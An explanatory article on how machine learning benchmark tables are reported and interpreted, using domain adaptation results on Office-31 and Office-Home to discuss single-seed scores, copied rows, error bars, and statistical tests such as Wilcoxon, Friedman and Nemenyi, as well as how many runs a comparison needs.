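# How machine learning benchmark tables are reported and what they can show: single seeds, bolded scores and averages over tasks

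## How a benchmark results table is built and read

A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. Machine learning papers usually report the comparison in a table with one row per method, one column per task and a score in each cell. Many tables end with an average column, which gives each method's unweighted mean score over all the tasks. Authors set the best score in each column in bold. When a paper presents a new method as an improvement, the table is normally the main evidence.

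Researchers disagree about what a benchmark results table must contain to count as evidence. Some think one score per cell is enough. Others want repeated runs and a statistical test of the differences, and still others think scores are comparable only if one team ran every method under the same conditions. Domain adaptation is a useful field for studying this dispute because its tables have kept nearly the same columns since 2015 and its researchers rely heavily on the average over tasks.

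### Domain adaptation and the Office datasets

A classifier trained on one kind of picture tends to do worse on another. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) gives the example of a model that recognises animals in photographs and now has to recognise them in unlabelled drawings. Domain adaptation is the attempt to close that gap. A method trains on labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain, and researchers then test it on the target. Each combination of source and target is called a transfer pair, written source→target, and counts as one task.

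The methods build on a backbone, a network that has learned general visual features from a large image collection such as ImageNet. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-stage cycle in which a model gains general knowledge during pre-training and reuses it for a particular task during adaptation. Early deep adaptation papers mostly used AlexNet as the backbone, and later ones mostly used ResNet-50, a much deeper network with 50 layers.

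Office-31 is the field's standard small dataset. It has 31 categories of office objects, such as keyboards and file cabinets, in three domains, which give six ordered transfer pairs. *Vision Transformer-based Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2024) lists 2,817 images in Amazon (A), taken from the shop's website, 795 in Webcam (W) and 498 in DSLR (D), taken with a digital single-lens reflex camera. These counts add up to 4,110, the total in *Attending to Discriminative Certainty for Domain Adaptation* (2019), but *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) and several later papers give 4,652.

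When the target domain is small, a few images can visibly change the score. With DSLR as the target and all 498 images in the test set, each image accounts for 0.2 percentage points, so 99.0 and 99.4 differ by two images. The pairs also differ greatly in difficulty. Webcam and DSLR images look alike, and even a network with no adaptation classifies nearly all images correctly on W→D. Transfer from Webcam or DSLR to Amazon is much harder.

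Hemanth Venkateswara and colleagues introduced the larger Office-Home dataset in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), arguing that existing datasets were too small to validate deep learning methods. It has about 15,500 images in 65 categories and four domains (Art, Clipart, Product and Real-World), which give twelve source-target pairs. The paper reports the size of the smallest category in each domain: 15 images in Art, 39 in Clipart, 38 in Product and 23 in Real-World.

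### A four-row example

The four rows below come from the Office-31 table of Musgrave and colleagues, who re-ran about twenty published methods on a ResNet-50 backbone and found smaller gains over old baselines than papers usually report. The columns are in the usual order for Office-31 papers, and bold marks the best of the four scores in each column.

| Method | A→W | D→W | W→D | A→D | D→A | W→A | Average |
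|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 77.4 | 91.3 | 98.1 | 78.3 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 81.3 |
| DANN | 91.7 | 96.3 | **99.4** | 87.5 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 86.7 |
| IM | 87.1 | **96.7** | **99.4** | 90.4 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 86.3 |
| MCC-DANN | **93.8** | **96.7** | **99.4** | **93.1** | **73.2** | **76.1** | **88.7** |

Source-only is the baseline: the backbone trains on labelled source images and then classifies target images with no adaptation at all.

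DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014). A second classifier learns to distinguish source images from target images by their features. A "gradient reversal" layer flips that classifier's training signal on the way back into the network, so the network learns features that look the same in both domains.

IM (information maximisation) works on the predictions for the target images. If $p_i$ is the vector of class probabilities for image $i$ and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, IM maximises

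$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i).$$

The first term rewards varied predictions across the $N$ images, and the second rewards a confident prediction for each image. MCC-DANN adds to DANN a minimum class confusion (MCC) term, which penalizes predictions that confuse one class with another.

DANN's average is 5.4 points above the baseline. Most of that gain comes from A→W, where DANN gains 14.3 points, and A→D, where it gains 9.2. On W→A it gains only 0.3, and IM scores one point lower than no adaptation. DANN's average is 0.4 points higher than IM's, but IM scores higher on three pairs, DANN on two, and they tie on W→D.

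Which scores are bolded depends on which methods the table includes. With four rows, MCC-DANN is best or joint best in every column. In the full table of thirty rows, it still has the best average but leads on only three of the six pairs. Of the other three, one method has the top score on D→A (74.5), another has the top score on D→W (97.6), and three methods tie for the top score on W→D (99.8).

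### What one cell contains

Training a network involves random choices, such as the starting values of new layers and the order in which the images arrive. A seed is the number that fixes those choices, and a run is one complete training or evaluation with one seed. Two runs of the same method on the same data usually end with somewhat different scores. Each cell in the example is the mean of five runs. Many papers average three, and many print a single number per cell without showing how much the runs varied. A paper can average its runs without reporting their spread, as Musgrave and colleagues did in their Office-31 table.

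Authors who do report one write it after a ± sign, and it can mean two things. For $n$ runs with scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$, the standard deviation is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

and the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$. The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ from one another. The standard error describes how precisely the $n$ runs pin down their mean, and it shrinks as runs accumulate. If three runs score 90, 91 and 92, the mean is 91, the standard deviation is 1.0 and the standard error about 0.58.

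A standard error is easy to mistake for a standard deviation. Long and colleagues described the ± in their 2015 table as a standard error, but *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) reprints their scores under the heading "mean ± std". A reader who trusts that heading will underestimate the standard deviation across runs, by a factor of 1.7 if there were three runs. Some rows also show ±0.0 because they belong to older methods that compute their answer from fixed features with no random step, so a repeat gives the same number. The zero doesn't show how the method would do on a fresh set of target images.

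Accuracy has two common definitions. Per-image accuracy (micro-averaged) is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly. Per-class accuracy (macro-averaged) is the mean of the accuracies within each category, so every category counts equally. If a model correctly classifies 81 of 90 images in one category and 5 of 10 in another, its per-image accuracy is 86% and its per-class accuracy is 70%. Because Office-31's categories vary in size, *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015) used per-class accuracy.

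Musgrave and colleagues measured how much the definition changes the score. On the Office-31 training images, the methods that beat source-only averaged 86.7 per image and 87.2 per class. On Office-Home, the per-image score was higher, at 67.9 compared with 66.7 per class. These differences are as large as the gap between DANN and IM in the example. They matter little within a table that uses one definition throughout, but they can distort comparisons between tables.

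Most papers test on the same target images that the method saw, without labels, during training. Musgrave and colleagues held back 20% of each domain for testing, which left less data for training. They say their numbers are lower than those in other papers because of these choices and per-class scoring. They also chose each method's settings by accuracy on target labels, which a real user would not have.

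### Where the rows come from

Authors usually run only their own method and perhaps a few baselines, and copy the remaining rows of their table from earlier publications. *Domain-Guided Conditional Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) marks copied rows with an asterisk. Other papers give this information in the text or not at all. *Class Distribution Alignment for Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2020) compares the mean of three runs of its own method with the best published results for the baselines.

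Much of the copying comes from the work of a group around Mingsheng Long at Tsinghua University, which published four methods in quick succession: DAN in the 2015 paper, then RTN, JAN and CDAN. The AlexNet source-only row in the DAN table, which averages 70.1, appears with the same scores in the JAN and CDAN tables. The CDAN table and then *Dual Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2020) reuse the JAN table's ResNet-50 source-only row, which averages 76.1. The corresponding row in the 2023 diffusion paper has no asterisk and averages 80.35. A method that only matched this newer baseline would therefore appear about four points better than the older one.

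Rows can also change when one paper copies them from another. The 2018 survey lists several sets of scores for DAN, taken from different papers. One set starts at 63.8 on A→W, where the original DAN paper reported 68.5. That set is identical to another row of the 2015 table, which belongs to a reduced variant that adapts only one layer of the network. At some point, the variant's scores were mislabeled as the full method's.

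A dash means that the authors had no score to print. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Residual Transfer Networks* (2016), the RTN paper, gives DANN scores for A→W, D→W and W→D and dashes for the other three pairs. The average column also has a dash, because an average over three pairs would not be comparable with averages over all six. *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks* (Long, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), the JAN paper, gives all six DANN scores and an average of 74.3, although it describes the DANN row as coming directly from the published paper.

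Some row labels need explaining. Both of those papers call DANN "RevGrad", after the gradient reversal. The source-only baseline may be labelled "CNN", "ERM" or the name of the backbone, so a row labelled "ResNet-50" normally means ResNet-50 with no adaptation. The caption usually names the backbone for the remaining rows. A table that covers two backbones usually has a separate block of rows for each, with the best score in each block in bold. The JAN table shows why the backbones are kept separate, since JAN on AlexNet averages 76.0 and ResNet-50 with no adaptation averages 76.1.

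Conventions for emphasis vary a little. *Deep Adversarial Domain Adaptation Based on Multi-layer Joint Kernelized Distance* (2020) bolds the best result and underlines the second best. Long and colleagues underlined only the second-best average in 2015. A bold score may not be reliably better, since bolding shows only which number is larger.

### How a table becomes a claim

Authors usually argue from a table by pointing to the highest average and counting the columns in which their method comes first. The 2020 kernelized-distance paper does both, citing its average on Office-31 and the best accuracy on 10 of the 12 Office-Home pairs.

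*Correlation-aware Adversarial Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (Rahman, Fookes and colleagues, 2019) shows the steps in more detail. Its method, CAADA, is built on AlexNet and combines a DANN-style domain classifier with a term that aligns the feature statistics of the two domains. The researchers ran each experiment three times and printed the means without a spread. The Office-31 table compares CAADA with the results in twelve other rows. For the results taken from the Tsinghua papers, it omits the ± values printed in those papers.

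The authors claimed state-of-the-art results on two pairs, A→W and A→D, and reported an average of 78.3, compared with 77.1 for the next-best method. CAADA leads the strongest rival by 1.7 points on A→W and 3.6 on A→D, but at least one earlier method scores higher on each of the other four pairs. Its lead in the average therefore comes from only two pairs. The authors had also used one of these, A→W, to try out values for the method's two main settings.

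According to the text, CAADA beats DANN on all six pairs, but both score 99.2 on W→D. JAN's average is given as 76.9, but its six cells average 76.0, the figure in the original paper. Neither error changes the order of the top rows. A reader can catch errors like these only by recomputing the columns.

The Office-Home table has a more serious problem. CAADA averages 48.19 there, and Rahman and colleagues report that it beats DANN by 3.25 points. However, the DANN row is identical to the one in Venkateswara and colleagues' paper, which used a VGG-F backbone, while CAADA uses AlexNet. The JAN row matches the AlexNet block of the CDAN paper, *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017). That block also gives DANN an average of 47.3, which would reduce CAADA's lead to 0.9 points. It lists two versions of CDAN that score higher than CAADA, at 49.9 and 51.0, but the 2019 table leaves them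 out. The choice of which rows to copy, and from where, probably affected this comparison more than any variation between runs.

### How the spread disappeared from Office-31 tables

Early deep adaptation papers repeated their experiments and reported a spread. In 2015, Long and colleagues gave a mean and standard error for every pair of domains. Deep learning papers had commonly used only A→W, D→W and W→D until then. Long and colleagues added the other three pairs "for completeness", which set the six-column format. The RTN, JAN and CDAN papers all describe three random experiments per task and have a ± in every Office-31 cell. The JAN paper states that its ± is the standard error. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) used five seeds per task on the Office data, but it also raises concerns about the dataset's label noise and small size.

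Papers first dropped the spread from some tables while keeping it in others. The RTN paper reports it in the six-pair table but not in a twelve-pair table for a related dataset, Office-Caltech. The CDAN paper reports it for Office-31 but not for the twelve pairs of Office-Home, and *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) follows the same pattern. Page width may be one reason, since twelve columns of means and errors hardly fit on a page. It cannot be the only reason, because the CDAN paper also omits the spread from a much narrower table of results on handwritten digits.

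Office-31 tables did not all stop reporting a spread at the same time. Venkateswara and colleagues printed scores to two decimals without a spread in 2017, as did Rahman and colleagues in 2019, but *Dual Adversarial Domain Adaptation* still had a ± in 2020. *OTAdapt* (2022) has neither a spread nor an average column, and the 2023 diffusion paper gives averages to two decimals with no spread. The average column never had a spread, even in the most careful early tables, although authors most often base their case on the average.

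Office-31 is still in use. *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) ranks 31 methods on each of its domain pairs, then averages the ranks. At least nine methods tie for first place on W→D.

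## The case for the plain table of single scores

The most permissive view of benchmark tables is that one score per cell is enough, without a measure of spread or a statistical test. The best arguments for it come from researchers who defend shared benchmarks in general. Supporters of this view accept noisy single scores because they allow fast comparison.

### Cheap comparison on a shared test

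The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits the rapid progress of machine learning to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can run immediately, and competing on challenge problems. A challenge problem has a public dataset, a fixed performance measure, a group of competitors and a public leaderboard. The score reduces a whole research contribution "essentially to a single number, which can be reproduced". Anyone can start re-running a rival's experiment within minutes, change one component and see whether the number improves. Donoho thinks the recent advances in machine vision and language processing would have taken much longer without this loop.

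The argument depends on all three practices. Donoho cites the Netflix Prize as a contest with shared data and a leaderboard but little sharing of code, so other teams couldn't build on the entries. Authors who copy rows from earlier Office-31 papers share the data but don't re-run the methods. Their comparisons take less work, but copying allows errors like the one in Rahman and colleagues' Office-Home table, where a copied row came from a different backbone.

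### Rankings that survive a new test set

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and author of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), makes a more specific defence in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming, but writes that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." According to statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet and used them repeatedly.

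Hardt's explanation is that the order of models carries over from one dataset to another, though their accuracy figures don't. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". One piece of evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that researchers designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

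In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of tiny pictures. Researchers had been tuning models against the original test images for almost ten years, which might have inflated the published scores.

The team drew new images from the original sources and followed the original selection procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they assembled 2,000 images, with two of the team's members acting as labellers. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr and had at least ten paid online workers judge whether each picture showed the intended object. They then sampled 10,000 images so that, within each category, workers had selected the new images about as often as the old ones.

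Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 10 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models changed little. Five of the ImageNet models illustrate this:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
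| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Both slopes are above 1, so each point of improvement on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. If later models had owed their scores to tuning on the old test images, their advantage should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues think scores more likely dropped because the new images were slightly harder. Small choices in building the test set had large effects. Average ImageNet accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the main new set, but 2.1 points above it on a set made from the images that workers selected most often. The straight-line pattern held on both sets.

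The re-test also supports the argument that gains accumulate even if single steps are noisy. From AlexNet to PNASNet, ImageNet accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one. However, a total like this doesn't show which steps contributed to it, and it can rise even if many of the reported improvements had no effect.

### What the re-test implies for small gaps

The order was much less stable among models with similar scores. Recht and colleagues list 34 models for CIFAR-10, which make 561 pairs. By a count from their table, only 25 pairs changed order on the new test, but 23 of those were among the 75 pairs originally within half a point of each other. Nearly a third of the close pairs therefore swapped, while no pair originally more than 0.8 points apart did.

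A lead of a few tenths therefore predicted the order on new images better than a coin toss, but was far from reliable. Some swaps probably come from noise in the new test set, since a score on 2,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 point. Office-31's target domains are of similar size or smaller. The experiment also used only one trained network per model, so it can't show whether a method that led by 0.3 points would lead again after retraining with another seed.

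*Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems human tests, says rankings are stable only if all the models trained on the same data. Hardt says the stability of rankings in the ImageNet era doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. A table that averages scores over six or twelve transfer pairs is a small benchmark of that kind.

Single runs usually identify the winner when leads are large. In *PhysicsBench* (2026), a set of leaderboards for models used in engineering design and simulation, averaging repeated runs changed the top model on only 1 of 28 boards. The median lead was 48.5% of the total score, while the median spread between runs was 1.2%. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), an 899-question test of language models, had the same top model in 94% of random half-samples of its questions, but it cautions against ranking models that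 are less than about two points apart.

### The cost of repeats and the ritual of testing

A table with ten methods and six transfer pairs takes 60 runs with one seed per cell and 300 with five. A team on a fixed budget could use the other 240 runs to test new ideas.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured how much compute proper repetition can take in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 simple environments, with about 334,000 runs for each combination. They drew small samples from these results and checked how often the usual 95% confidence intervals missed the true value. They concluded that researchers need at least 100 seeds per combination to trust the intervals. Highly cited papers had used one, three or five, so reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more compute.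 Identifying the best of several similar algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

These results also suggest that error bars from a few runs can look rigorous without being reliable. In 2010, Chris Drummond and Nathalie Japkowicz argued more broadly that machine learning researchers follow fixed rules about datasets, measures and significance tests as a ritual, and that reviewers aren't critical enough of results that obey the rules. If they were right, requiring a significance test in every table might add to the ritual without improving anyone's judgement.

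But neither critique justifies the plain table. Drummond and Japkowicz objected to routine benchmark comparison as a whole, not only to the tests. Jordan and colleagues advise researchers to soften their claims about rankings and to add targeted experiments on how an algorithm works. Even if three runs are too few to measure uncertainty, a single run can't measure it at all. Limited compute is also a weaker excuse on small datasets, since the Tsinghua group ran each Office-31 pair three times in 2016.

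### A good benchmark and a better method

In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give a different defense of leaving out error bars. Their benchmark tests how well methods forecast and reconstruct physical systems, sometimes from noisy or scarce data. Each method gets twelve scores per dataset and an average. They wrote in a conference checklist that the benchmark's merit "doesn't depend on the statistical significance of individual scores" and that they had therefore largely omitted error bars.

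This is reasonable as a claim about a benchmark. A dataset, a scoring rule and a hidden test set can be well designed even if nobody knows whether the first-placed method is better than the second. But the claim doesn't justify conclusions about the methods. Wyder and colleagues also warn that researchers who report their own scores can keep retraining until they get a good one. Their main table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

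That table shows why the spread matters. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, an LSTM network averages 64.5 and a DeepONet network averages 57.8. One of DeepONet's twelve scores, for long-range forecasting, has a standard deviation of 40.5. A change of that size would move its average by 3.4 points, half the gap between the two methods. Yet the average column has ±0.00 for every method, which can hardly be the variation between runs.

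### Leaving correction to later papers

Even critics of single runs see some value in them. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, a study of how much seeds affect scores, concedes that "the result of a single experiment is better than no result at all". Picard compares this to physics, where researchers announce first results quickly and later confirm or refute them. Donoho acknowledges that a set of random tweaks can win a close competition through noise, but expects community review to pick out the advances that matter.

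Such corrections do happen, and Musgrave and colleagues found smaller gains in their re-runs. But the re-runs came in 2021, six years after the six-column Office-31 table appeared, and by then many papers had built on the earlier scores. Picard thinks deep learning lacks the second half of the physics process, because its researchers never run enough reproductions to confirm a result.

Incentives make this worse. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" in machine learning, under which a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the best existing score. Researchers therefore have more to gain from a new top score than from checking an old one.

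### Choosing a method and showing that it is better

A practitioner who has to pick a method today has an easier problem than a researcher who claims an improvement. Suppose the true accuracies of two methods differ by $\Delta$, and each printed score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The higher score then belongs to the worse method with probability

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

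where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wrong choice costs $\Delta$, so the expected loss is $\Delta$ times this probability. It is small when the methods are nearly equal, because a mistake costs little, and small when they are far apart, because mistakes are rare. At its largest it is about $0.24\sigma$.

If $\sigma$ is 0.5 points, a practitioner who chooses by single scores loses at most 0.12 points on average. The loss is largest when the true gap between the methods is about 0.53 points, and the table then puts the worse method first 23% of the time. A practitioner can accept a loss that small, but a 23% chance of being wrong is too high for a researcher who claims that the first-placed method is better.

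The practitioner's calculation assumes that errors are equally likely to favour either method, but they aren't if authors tuned their own method more carefully than the baselines. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* also points out that new methods often perform worse than expected on datasets similar to the ones in their papers.

The method with the best average may not be the best one for a particular task. Oh (2026) argues in *Position* that a slightly higher mean shows only that a method ranks first on average. In the four-row Office-31 example, DANN has a higher average than IM, but a practitioner whose problem resembled A→D would do better with IM, which scores 2.9 points higher on that pair.

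## The case for reporting uncertainty and testing differences

On a stricter view, a benchmark score reported without a measure of its variation can't support a claim that one method is better than another. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing language models, treats an evaluation as an experiment that yields a noisy estimate. Researchers have largely reported the result as if it were an exact measurement. If one method leads by half a point, and repeating the experiment could move either score by a whole point, the lead is weak evidence that the method is better.

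A score can vary with the tasks chosen, the randomness in training, or the particular images or questions in the test set. Each kind of variation needs its own calculation, and a statistical test that accounts for one can miss the others.

### The Wilcoxon test over tasks

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, asks whether one method's wins across datasets could be due to chance in the choice of tasks. Each dataset counts as one observation, so the sample size is the number of datasets, regardless of how many runs or images produced each score. Demšar assumes that the scores themselves are reliable.

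Demšar considers the obvious choice, a paired t-test on the differences, unsafe here. It assumes that a one-point gain means the same on every dataset. With fewer than about 30 datasets, it also requires the differences to be normally distributed, and a single extreme dataset can distort it. On Office-31, DANN's large gain on A→W could do this.

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead, which uses the order of the differences and ignores their exact size:

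1. Subtract one method's score from the other's on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by absolute size, with 1 for the smallest. Equal differences share their average rank.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets where the first method won ($R^+$) and of those where the second won ($R^-$). Split the ranks of zero differences evenly between the sums, and drop one zero if their number is odd.
4. Take the smaller sum, $T$, and compare it with a table of critical values.

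Demšar's example compares two versions of the decision-tree program C4.5 on 14 datasets, one with a setting left at zero and one with it tuned. The tuned version did better on ten datasets, worse on two and the same on two. The rank sums were 93 and 12. The difference is significant at the 5% level because the smaller sum is below 21, the critical value for 14 datasets.

The p-value is calculated by counting patterns of wins and losses. If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so all $2^N$ patterns of signs across $N$ tasks are equally probable. With six tasks there are 64 patterns. The two most extreme are six wins and six losses, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. A single loss raises it to at least 4/64, or 0.063, even if the loss is on the task with the smallest difference. With six tasks, the result is therefore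 significant at 5% only if one method wins on all six.

Applied to the four-row Office-31 table from Musgrave and colleagues, the test gives these results:

| Comparison | Gap in average | Pairs won / tied / lost | $T$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN vs source-only | 5.4 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| IM vs source-only | 5.0 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 1 | 0.063 |
| MCC-DANN vs DANN | 2.0 | 5 / 1 / 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
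| DANN vs IM | 0.4 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 7 | 1.00 |

IM gains five points on average, but the gain is not significant at the 5% level because IM scores one point lower on one pair. MCC-DANN never scores below DANN, but their tie on W→D leaves only five usable pairs, and five pairs can't give a p-value below 0.063. Demšar advises against rounding scores before the test because rounding creates ties.

On Office-Home's twelve pairs, a method can lose up to four and still pass, provided those four have the smallest gaps. The simpler sign test, which only counts wins, requires six wins out of six or ten out of twelve. Both tests assume independent tasks, which is doubtful for transfer pairs that share domains.

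Failing to reach significance on six tasks is therefore poor evidence that two methods are equal. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, make the same criticism of Demšar's tests, because machine learning papers often use only three to five datasets. For so few datasets, they point to a 2017 proposal by Dror and colleagues to test each dataset separately, correct for the number of tests, and accept a method only if it improves results on every dataset.

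### Comparing many methods at once

A table with seven methods has 21 pairs to compare. If all seven were equally good, 21 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. Demšar therefore recommends starting with the Friedman test, a test of whether any of the methods differ.

The test ranks the $k$ methods on each of $N$ datasets, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks to get $R_j$. If the methods are equivalent, the average ranks should be close together. The statistic measures how far they spread:

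$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

Because this version rejects too rarely, Demšar prefers a corrected form, $F_F=(N-1)\chi_F^2/(N(k-1)-\chi_F^2)$. If the result is significant, the Nemenyi test then identifies which methods differ. Two methods do so if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$CD=q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

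where $q_\alpha$ comes from a table and grows with the number of methods.

In the four-row example, the average ranks are 1.25 for MCC-DANN, 2.42 for IM, 2.50 for DANN and 3.83 for source-only. $F_F$ is 10.1, well above the critical value of 3.29, so at least some of the methods differ. The critical difference is 1.91, and only MCC-DANN and source-only have average ranks that far apart.

Demšar introduced the critical-difference diagram to display such results. It places the methods along a line by average rank, with the best on the right, and a thick bar joins any group whose members don't differ significantly. Here one bar would join MCC-DANN, IM and DANN, and another would join IM, DANN and source-only. Demšar warns against concluding that a method under both bars, such as DANN, belongs to both groups, since the data are insufficient to show which one it belongs to.

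The critical difference grows quickly with the number of rows. For ten methods on six tasks it is 5.5, and the largest possible gap between average ranks is 9. An author who only wants to compare a new method with the others can do better by testing only the $k-1$ pairs that include it. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/(k-1)$, the next with $\alpha/(k-2)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. For authors who want to compare every pair, García and Herrera (2008) extended Demšar's set of procedures.

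Six tasks are too few even for Holm's procedure if the p-values come from the Wilcoxon test. With two baselines, the smaller p-value has to be at most 0.025, but the smallest possible with six tasks is 0.031, so a method that beats both baselines on every task would still not show a significant difference.

### What changes when an experiment is repeated

Demšar's tests take the score in each cell as given. Bouthillier and colleagues studied how much that score would change if researchers repeated the whole experiment, including the choice of settings. They used five tasks: classifying small images, segmenting photographs, two language tasks, and predicting how protein fragments bind to immune molecules.

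The team varied one source of randomness at a time, using 200 seeds for each. The sources were the split of the data into training and test sets, the random cropping and flipping of images, the network's initial weights, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training), and the order of the examples. To vary the split, they drew a new training set with replacement from the full dataset and tested on examples left out of it. They also ran 20 independent searches for good settings with each of three common search methods.

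Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and the search for settings caused about as much as the initial weights. A paper that repeats its runs with new seeds but keeps the same data split and settings therefore measures only part of the variance. The ± values in the early Office-31 tables have this limitation because the repeats used the same images.

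### The ideal estimate and the cheap one

An ideal estimate of a method's performance repeats the whole procedure, including the search for settings. If a search takes $T$ training runs, $k$ repeats take about $k \times T$ runs. Searching once and reusing the chosen settings for all $k$ repeats reduces this to about $k+T$.

The drawback of the cheap estimate is that its repeats share the same settings, which may happen to suit the method unusually well or badly. The results are then correlated. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the average correlation between results, the variance of their mean is

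$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

More repeats shrink the first term, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a hundred repeats has about the same variance as the average of nine independent ones.

Randomizing more of the experiment makes the average more precise because it lowers the correlation between repeats. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, the average of a hundred repeats was at most about as precise as that of two ideal ones. When they varied only the data split, a hundred repeats were equivalent to between two and ten ideal ones. Varying everything except the settings raised the range to between two and a hundred, depending on the task. A hundred repeats took 21 hours by the faster method and 1,070 by the ideal one, about 51 times as long. Full randomization with the faster method takes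 no more computation than varying only the initial weights, so there is little reason to vary the weights alone.

### Requiring a method to win three runs in four

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding whether method A is better than method B. The rule is based on $P(A>B)$, the probability that A scores higher in a single pair of runs. Researchers estimate this probability as the share of paired runs in which A scores higher.

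A value of 0.5 means that neither method has an advantage. But with enough runs, even a trivial advantage becomes statistically significant, so the rule also sets 0.75 as the threshold for a meaningful advantage. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations between their means.

Bouthillier and colleagues compute a 95% confidence interval for $P(A>B)$ by repeatedly resampling the pairs of runs. They accept A as better if the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. This is less strict than requiring A to win three-quarters of the runs. If A won 20 of 29, or 69%, the interval would extend from roughly 0.52 to 0.86, and A would pass. They calculate that 29 runs per method are enough to keep both false positives and missed improvements at 5% when the true probability is 0.75.

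They compared three rules in simulations based on their five tasks:

| Rule | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Compare single runs | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs with a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Use $P(A>B)$ with a standard of 0.75 | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs did so badly because the team set the threshold at about two standard deviations, to match the average published improvement. The rule therefore rejected real gains of one or one and a half standard deviations. A t-test avoids this by adjusting its threshold to the observed variation and the number of runs. Besides averages over seeds, readers need a sensible standard for judging the gap between them.

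### How many runs a gap needs

A researcher can estimate the required number of runs before starting. Suppose two methods have the same run-to-run standard deviation $\sigma$, and the researcher wants to detect a true gap of $\delta$. The usual targets are a 5% two-sided significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of runs per method is then

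$$n\approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the power, and the 2 from the fact that both scores are noisy.

| True gap | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| $2\sigma$ | 4 |
| $\sigma$ | 16 |
| $\sigma/2$ | 63 |
| $\sigma/4$ | 252 |

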